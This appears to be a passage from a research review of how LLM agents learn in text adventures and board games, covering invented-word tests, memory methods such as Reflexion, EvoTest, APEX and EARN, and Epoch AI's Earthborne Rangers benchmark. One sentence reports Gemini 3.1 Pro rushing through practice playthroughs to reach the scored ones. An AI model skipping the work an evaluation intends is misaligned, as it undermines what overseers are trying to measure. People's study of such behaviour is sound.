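*Plant in Cupboard, Orange on Rably, Inat Aphone* (Jordan, Hakimov and Schlangen, 2025) tries to separate prior knowledge from learning during play. Its text game, AdventureGame, gives the player 50 turns to deliver three objects to the right places in a house. In the ordinary version, a model can use common sense about where things are and what verbs like "open" do. In the harder of the two levels, the objects start inside closed containers and further from their destinations.

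Other versions replace some of the words with invented ones:

- **A few words:** The game replaces three nouns and one verb, and explains the verb. To put the book on the shelf, the player might type "aphon decte on stord".
- **More words:** The game replaces nine nouns and three verbs. It lists the verbs without explaining them, so the model has to try each one and learn from the result.
- **All content words:** The game replaces every noun for a room or object, every verb for an action, and the adjectives that describe an object's state. The task is to change the states of objects instead of delivering them.

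The table shows how many of the 16 games in each version a model completed:

| Model | Ordinary words, easy | Ordinary words, hard | A few invented | More invented | All content words invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 12 | 13 | 16 | 16 | 15 |
| o3-mini | 12 | 14 | 14 | 7 | 14 |
| GPT-4o | 11 | 7 | 13 | 7 | 7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 10 | 5 | 11 | 6 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 10 | 9 | 7 | 4 | 0 |

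Claude evidently learned the new words from the game's feedback and used them. DeepSeek-V3 did worse with each increase in invented words, as we would expect of a model that relies on familiar ones. o3-mini probably recovered in the last column because the layout is simpler, with only four rooms in a line and no hidden objects. A person who played five games of each kind completed them all.

Jordan and colleagues also tested how much knowing the house in advance helps, by showing models the rooms before play. In the hard games with ordinary words, this raised Claude's result from 13 to 15 but lowered o3-mini's from 14 to 12. Differences this small mean little with only 16 games.

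These games show whether a model can learn a fact during an episode, but 50 turns is too short to test a gap as long as the one between the key and the magnet. Invented words also prevent the agent from using general knowledge to connect the two. If the game calls the magnet a "decte", the agent has to discover what a decte attracts before it can infer that the decte might lift the key.

### Which remedy answers which question?

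The simplest way to avoid contamination is to build new games, but designers still need to check that models don't recognise them. *OmniGameArena* (2026) does this by showing a model screenshots and testing whether it can identify the game and describe its rules. The paper reports that models readily recognise the games in existing benchmarks.

No one remedy removes every kind of prior knowledge:

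| Remedy | What it controls for | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| New games | Walkthroughs of that particular game | Models may know similar games, and people may later publish solutions |
| Hidden test games, as in ARC-AGI-3 | Published solutions and practice on the exact games | Developers can train models on similar public games |
| Altered rules or maps | Memorised routes and rules | A low score may mean that the agent forgot the change, or that old habits got in the way |
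| Invented words | The usual meanings of words and the common sense attached to them | Whether the agent could connect familiar things |
| Questions about the agent's own episode | Answers that a guide could supply | Models may learn the fixed question templates, as *EMemBench* acknowledges |

GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect scores on ARC-AGI-3's hidden games and Claude Opus 5's success in Derek James's dungeon can't have come from walkthroughs, so recall from training doesn't explain everything strong models do. But the player sees the whole board in the ARC games, and the dungeon has only ten rooms, so neither result shows that an agent can keep track of clues across a world the size of *FireRed*.

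The knowing-doing gap appears again when the rules are altered. Li, Krishnan and Padman edited the policy that an agent had to follow, and models read the change correctly but acted on it in only 22% to 72% of cases. An agent that walks to a city's old location on a rearranged map may therefore have remembered the new location but failed to act on it.

A designer could test memory for clues by putting the key in a different place in each episode while keeping the behaviour of magnets, iron and locks the same. The agent could still use general knowledge about magnets but could not rely on a memorised route. Programs that generate text games can already do this. They are less likely to produce the stranger links that make many adventure games hard, such as guards who let the player into a city in exchange for a drink from another city's rooftop, so this test would probably leave such links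 out.

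## Do agents learn from earlier attempts at the same game?

If the designer leaves the key in the drain and lets the agent start again, an agent that has kept the line "the magnet in the storeroom lifts the key out of the drain" can fetch the magnet first, without having to work out the connection again. In text adventures that restart in the same state, agents with this kind of memory improve from one attempt to the next, though they often settle into a mediocre routine. In a complicated board game, leading models showed almost no sign of learning from practice in July 2026, but some of them did a few months later.

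### What should an agent keep after the game ends?

Choosing what to keep is easier after an episode than during it, because a model can read the whole log and see how things turned out. But the log records only what happened, so if the agent saw a key and a magnet but never used them together, the model still has to make that connection itself.

How far a lesson carries over depends on what the next game has in common with the last one:

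| Lesson | Same game, same start | Same game, key moved | Different game |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact commands that opened the door | Works | Fails at the drain | Useless |
| "The iron key is in the drain in the yard" | Works | Misleads the agent | Useless |
| "A magnet can lift iron things that are out of reach" | Works | Works | Works if there is a magnet |
| "Write down what out-of-reach objects are made of" | Helps | Helps | Helps |

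Lessons lower in the table apply more widely, but the agent has to work out more for itself to use them. It can type a stored list of commands without understanding them, but to use the advice about magnets, it has to recognise that a ring of nails at the bottom of a well is the same kind of problem as a key in a drain.

### Rewriting the instructions between attempts

In Reflexion (2023), the best-known early method, the model writes a critique of what went wrong after each episode, and the harness adds the critique to the prompt for the next attempt. He, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *EvoTest* that this changes too little, because an agent with good advice may still explore badly or fail to consult its memory.

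In their method, a second model reads the transcript after each episode and proposes new versions of the whole setup:

- **The prompt**, which contains the strategy.
- **The memory**, which has one table of actions that came just before a gain in points and another of action patterns that led nowhere.
- **The settings**, such as the temperature, which controls how varied the model's output is.
- **The routines**, which determine when the agent consults its memory and condense the game's log into milestones such as "found the map".

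The harness then picks the old setup or one of the new ones, whichever has the highest value of

μ + β√(log N / (1 + n))

where μ is the setup's average score so far, n is the number of episodes that used it, N is the total number of episodes, and β controls how strongly the harness favours untried setups. If a new setup gets one lucky score and then fails, its average falls and the harness can return to the old one.

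He and colleagues tested this on six Jericho games with 110 steps per attempt. Their measure is the average share of the maximum score over all attempts, so an agent that learns early does better than one that learns late. These are some of the results with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the player:

| What carries over | *Detective* | *Library* | *Zork I* | Mean of six games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21% | 15% | 3% | 11% |
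| Transcripts of earlier attempts | 25% | 18% | 4% | 13% |
| Passages found by search | 32% | 24% | 7% | 18% |
| A running summary | 45% | 33% | 12% | 25% |
| Reflexion's critiques | 58% | 41% | 9% | 32% |
| EvoTest's revised setup | 94% | 77% | 14% | 47% |

The transcripts helped the least, although they contained the most detail. Within a single episode, the full history has often been the best memory, but across episodes this model evidently needed to be given the conclusions from earlier attempts.

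EvoTest's lead comes mainly from *Detective* and *Library*. In the other four games, it averaged 28%, compared with 23% for Reflexion. Revising the strategy in the prompt also mattered more than storing actions in memory tables. In *Detective*, the score fell from 94% to 52% without prompt revisions, but only to 82% without the memory tables.

### Settling for a routine

Learning from success can stop an agent from finding anything better. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) call this "exploration collapse" in *APEX*. They gave agents 20 attempts at a small maze. The Reflexion agent learned a reliable route to a 40-point reward and never found the 80-point one, which an agent without memory sometimes reached by chance. In most of the three Jericho games they examined, Reflexion raised the average score but lowered the best one. *Just-In-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that memory-based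 agents stopped improving early in a series of 50 attempts because they relied too much on familiar patterns.

In a puzzle, an agent that repeats whatever earned points has no reason to go back to the drain.

Li and colleagues' method, APEX, keeps a map of milestones and their requirements. Every few episodes, a model searches summaries of recent attempts for things the agent noticed or could have done but never pursued, and adds them to the map. The harness chooses among milestones whose requirements the agent has met, always picking untried ones first.

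The map also passes credit back to steps that earn no points themselves. The credit for a milestone v is

G(v) = r(v) + γ ΣG(u)

where r(v) is the reward for v, the sum covers the attempted milestones that v directly makes possible, and γ is between 0 and 1. If opening the door earns 10 points and γ is 0.9, getting the key receives a credit of 9 and taking the magnet 8.1. The agent has to open the door once before any credit can flow back, so this helps it repeat a solution rather than find one.

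With Gemini 3 Flash, APEX had the highest average over the last five of 50 attempts in all nine games tested. Here are five of them, in each game's own points:

| Game | No memory | Reflexion | EvoTest | APEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Zork I* | 39.8 | 59.8 | 42.0 | 73.0 |
| *Deephome* | 17.2 | 29.6 | 56.8 | 103.4 |
| *Pentari* | 6.0 | 10.0 | 16.0 | 46.0 |
| *Ludicorp* | 13.6 | 35.0 | 48.0 | 58.8 |
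| *Detective* | 70.0 | 144.0 | 314.0 | 322.0 |

EvoTest beat Reflexion in six of the nine games but did much worse in *Zork I*, the reverse of their order in He and colleagues' test, so the ranking of these methods depends on the model. All these methods did far worse than GPT-6 Astra did in single, longer attempts.

Agents often fail to repeat their best result. *Actions Should EARN Their Credit* (Sun, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) measured how often each of the last four attempts matched the best score of the whole series. In five Jericho games with 50 attempts of 50 steps, EvoTest did this 55% of the time and JitRL 5%. JitRL, the method from *Just-In-Time Reinforcement Learning*, makes actions more likely if they led to points before.

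Sun and colleagues' own method, EARN, managed it every time. It gives less credit for scores the agent has already reached repeatedly, which pushes the agent to look further. For the last four attempts, it replays the best stored route, as long as each situation matches the record. In those attempts, the harness skipped 79% to 86% of the model calls for proposing actions. This secures a good final score with few such calls, but mostly by repeating stored commands.

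### Practising a board game

*Earthborne Rangers* is a board game in which the player explores a wilderness, mostly by playing cards. It is obscure enough that models are unlikely to have memorised it. In Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026), models played the first five in-game days 10 or 30 times. They had the rulebook, a card database and a map, and the researchers encouraged them to take notes. Only the last fifth of the playthroughs counted towards the score, so the rest served as practice.

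The score is the number of objectives completed, out of 21. The scores of Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed roughly flat over 30 playthroughs, far below the 20 that an experienced player had reached. Newer models started higher and scored somewhat better than those from a year earlier, but they improved no more with practice.

Their worst tactical mistakes involved fatigue. When the player suffers fatigue, cards move from the top of the deck to a separate pile, and the day ends when the deck is empty. Less fatigue therefore means more turns:

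| Player | Fatigue per round | Rounds per day |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | about 0.6 | about 15 |
| GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.1 | about 7.7 |
| Random play | 3.5 | about 5.3 |

An expert deals with dangerous creatures and obstacles before pursuing an objective. The models often went straight for the objective and took the fatigue.

The models also experimented very little. Before each playthrough, the player builds a 24-card deck, and the strongest deck may allow twice the score of the weakest. Epoch AI grouped the possible decks into 32 types. Depending on the model, between half and all of the practice playthroughs used the same type. Opus 4.8 tried about a fifth to a quarter as many decks as the older GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.1. In some runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro ended playthroughs 21 to 24 as fast as it could to reach the ones that counted.

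### Is the problem writing the lesson or using it?

An agent can fail to learn because it writes poor notes or because it can't put good ones into practice. To separate the two, Epoch AI gave models a strategy guide with all the advice an experienced player could think of. The models completed 2 to 3.5 more objectives with the guide but still fell well short of the expert.

If poor notes had been the only problem, the guide should have closed most of the gap. The models evidently also had trouble applying advice, at least in this form. A player told to "avoid fatigue" still has to work out in every round what that means for the cards on the table.

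Epoch AI later replaced the guide with one that recommends a specific deck and lists the steps to take, and reported a larger effect. This suggests that models are better at following instructions than applying principles, although the new guide may just contain better advice. Swapping notes between models would be a further test. If a strong model played badly with a weak model's notes, and the weak model played well with the strong one's, writing the notes would be the main problem.

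He and colleagues' results allow a similar comparison. In three Jericho games, they varied both the model that played and the model that revised the setup. These are the average shares of the maximum score:

| Who revises the setup | Qwen3-32B plays | Gemini 2.5 Flash plays |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 35% | 39% |
| o3 | 40% | 47% |

A better writer added 5 to 8 points and a better player added 4 to 6, so both mattered about equally here.

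When an agent follows a wrong lesson exactly, its failure is evidence that the lesson is wrong. *Meta-TTL* (2026) gives an example from six attempts at the game *Balances*, between which a second model revises a list of commands for the player. In one cave, the player finds a pair of scales, and taking coins off them traps the player inside. The second model guessed that the player should add a silver coin to the left side. The player did exactly that and failed, so the second model dropped the guess instead of rewording it. If the player had ignored the advice, its failure would not have been evidence against the guess. Replacing the coin turned out to be the answer, and the score rose from 10 in the first attempt to 25 in the sixth.

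### What changed by late 2026?

Epoch AI has since revised its test, as described in its *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*. A model now normally plays ten times, and its score is the better of its last two playthroughs. To measure learning, Epoch AI also ran models with only two playthroughs and told them to score as high as possible right away. The difference between the two results is the gain from practice. It measures learning better than the final score does, because a strong model may play well from the start.

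In July, the gains from earlier attempts were around zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had gained five objectives in one experimental setting, and other leading models had gained two or three. In *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, Ou names Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 as the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs.

The comparison with people is approximate. Thirteen people completed the study, and the best reached all 21 objectives. Epoch AI measured their improvement from their first two playthroughs to their last two. Participants knew that the first two didn't count, so they may have experimented more at the start, which would exaggerate their improvement. However, Epoch AI saw no one treat the early games as unimportant.

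GPT-6 Astra improved the scores in a different way, by exploiting one overpowered card. Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou*, a page listing that researcher's work, reports that Astra used the card to reach a perfect score on more than half of its attempts. The best human player had used the same card. Epoch AI banned it because it lets players avoid much of the fatigue and travel that the test is about. Earlier models had played the card without seeing what it could do, which is the same kind of failure as carrying a magnet past a drain.

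Scores also depended heavily on when the harness compacted the history. Epoch AI found that compacting at 250,000 tokens, rather than near the limit of the context window, raised GPT-5.5's score by 13.3 percentage points and lowered Claude Fable 5's by 11.9. Those differences amount to about 2.8 and 2.5 objectives, as much as the first strategy guide added. Only the Fable models benefited much from the longer history, so Epoch AI still lets them keep more history before compaction than the other models.

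When Generality Labs audited the benchmark in July, it found that agents left contradictions in their notes and often filled them with anecdotes instead of long-term strategies. It suggested making agents reorganise their notes regularly. Epoch AI declined because it wants to measure whether models do this on their own. It says more capable models now take better notes.

ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* also reports that leading models' learning speed on its long interactive tasks appears to double roughly every three months.

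### Learning without starting again

An agent can also learn general lessons within one long episode. The generated *AgentOdyssey* games never reset, and some of their rules are hidden. In one game, enemies are stronger between midnight and 1 a.m. Each step takes ten minutes of game time, so a run of 500 steps covers about three and a half days, which gives the agent only three or four nights to notice the pattern.

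Zhang and colleagues gave agents a multiple-choice quiz about the game's world before and after play, and another about their own actions afterwards. They discarded games that models already knew too much about. In *Remnant*, whose main quest has 24 stages, GPT-5 did as follows with different memories:

| Memory | World quiz, before | World quiz, after | Quiz on own actions | Stages completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
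| Full history | 36.5% | 71.3% | 91.8% | 3 |
| Full history with summaries | 32.2% | 61.7% | 92.2% | 2 |
| Similarity search and recent steps | 34.8% | 56.5% | 46.5% | 2 |
| Similarity search | 32.2% | 48.7% | 70.9% | 1 |
| Recent steps | 31.3% | 40.9% | 58.7% | 1 |

GPT-5 learned about the game world as it played. With the full history, its knowledge grew until about step 300, then levelled off because it had stopped exploring.

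Remembering its own actions didn't get the agent far in the game, though. With the full history, it answered over 90% of the questions about its actions correctly but completed three stages, compared with nine for the human player. In three runs with similarity search alone, its quiz score ranged from 61% to 84%, and it completed one stage each time. An agent that does little also has fewer actions to remember. When Zhang and colleagues added written reflection to the similarity search, GPT-5 scored 72.9% on the quiz about its actions without picking up a single object.

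Reflection didn't help the full-history agent either. It completed two stages instead of three, and the extra text filled its context window before the run ended. Zhang and colleagues suspect that reasoning models already reflect before each action.

The agents didn't use some lessons that were available to them. They kept trying to enter restricted areas during fights, although their history included error messages showing that this was impossible. They also left behind objects that weren't mentioned in the current quest but were needed later as ingredients. In Zhang and colleagues' illustration of good play, the player writes down the recipe for a key because it won't appear again, then reads the note after gathering the materials. None of the agents tested learned to do this.

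Training the model on its own experience during play had mixed results. In a simpler game, Qwen3-4B completed six of 17 stages with recent steps alone and seven when training was added. But its score on the world quiz fell from 9.1% to 3.6%, probably because the training damaged its general ability with language.

### Which lessons carry over?

The Jericho tests make learning unusually easy because the game restarts in the same state and points usually arrive right after the action that earned them. A harness can therefore find a useful action by checking what came before a score increase.

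Sun and colleagues also tested EARN on the school-science tasks of ScienceWorld, where the objects, materials or surroundings changed between attempts. A stored route may then fail, but knowledge about individual actions can still help. In ten attempts at a task about electrical conductivity, EARN averaged 87.3 over the last four, compared with 27.8 for EvoTest and 10.0 for Reflexion. Running 30 attempts instead of ten didn't raise EARN's score in any of the five tasks, and in this one it fell to 75.0. The later attempts may have been harder, so the drop is weak evidence that more practice hurts.

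*Earthborne Rangers* gives much less direct feedback. An agent that finishes with six objectives can't tell from the total whether it missed the others because of its deck, its route or a few careless rounds. It also has to discover what the 21 objectives are. This may explain why models didn't learn which decks were good, but it doesn't explain the fatigue, because they could see the cards leaving their deck, just as the *AgentOdyssey* agents could read the error messages.

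Clear feedback therefore helps an agent identify a lesson but doesn't ensure that the agent will use it. So far, the most reliable lessons are specific ones that the agent has already tested, in games where the same situation comes up again. An agent replaying an adventure game should keep exact facts, such as where the key is and what lifted it. It also needs a list of the obstacles it never solved, because the points it has earned don't show which obstacles remain.
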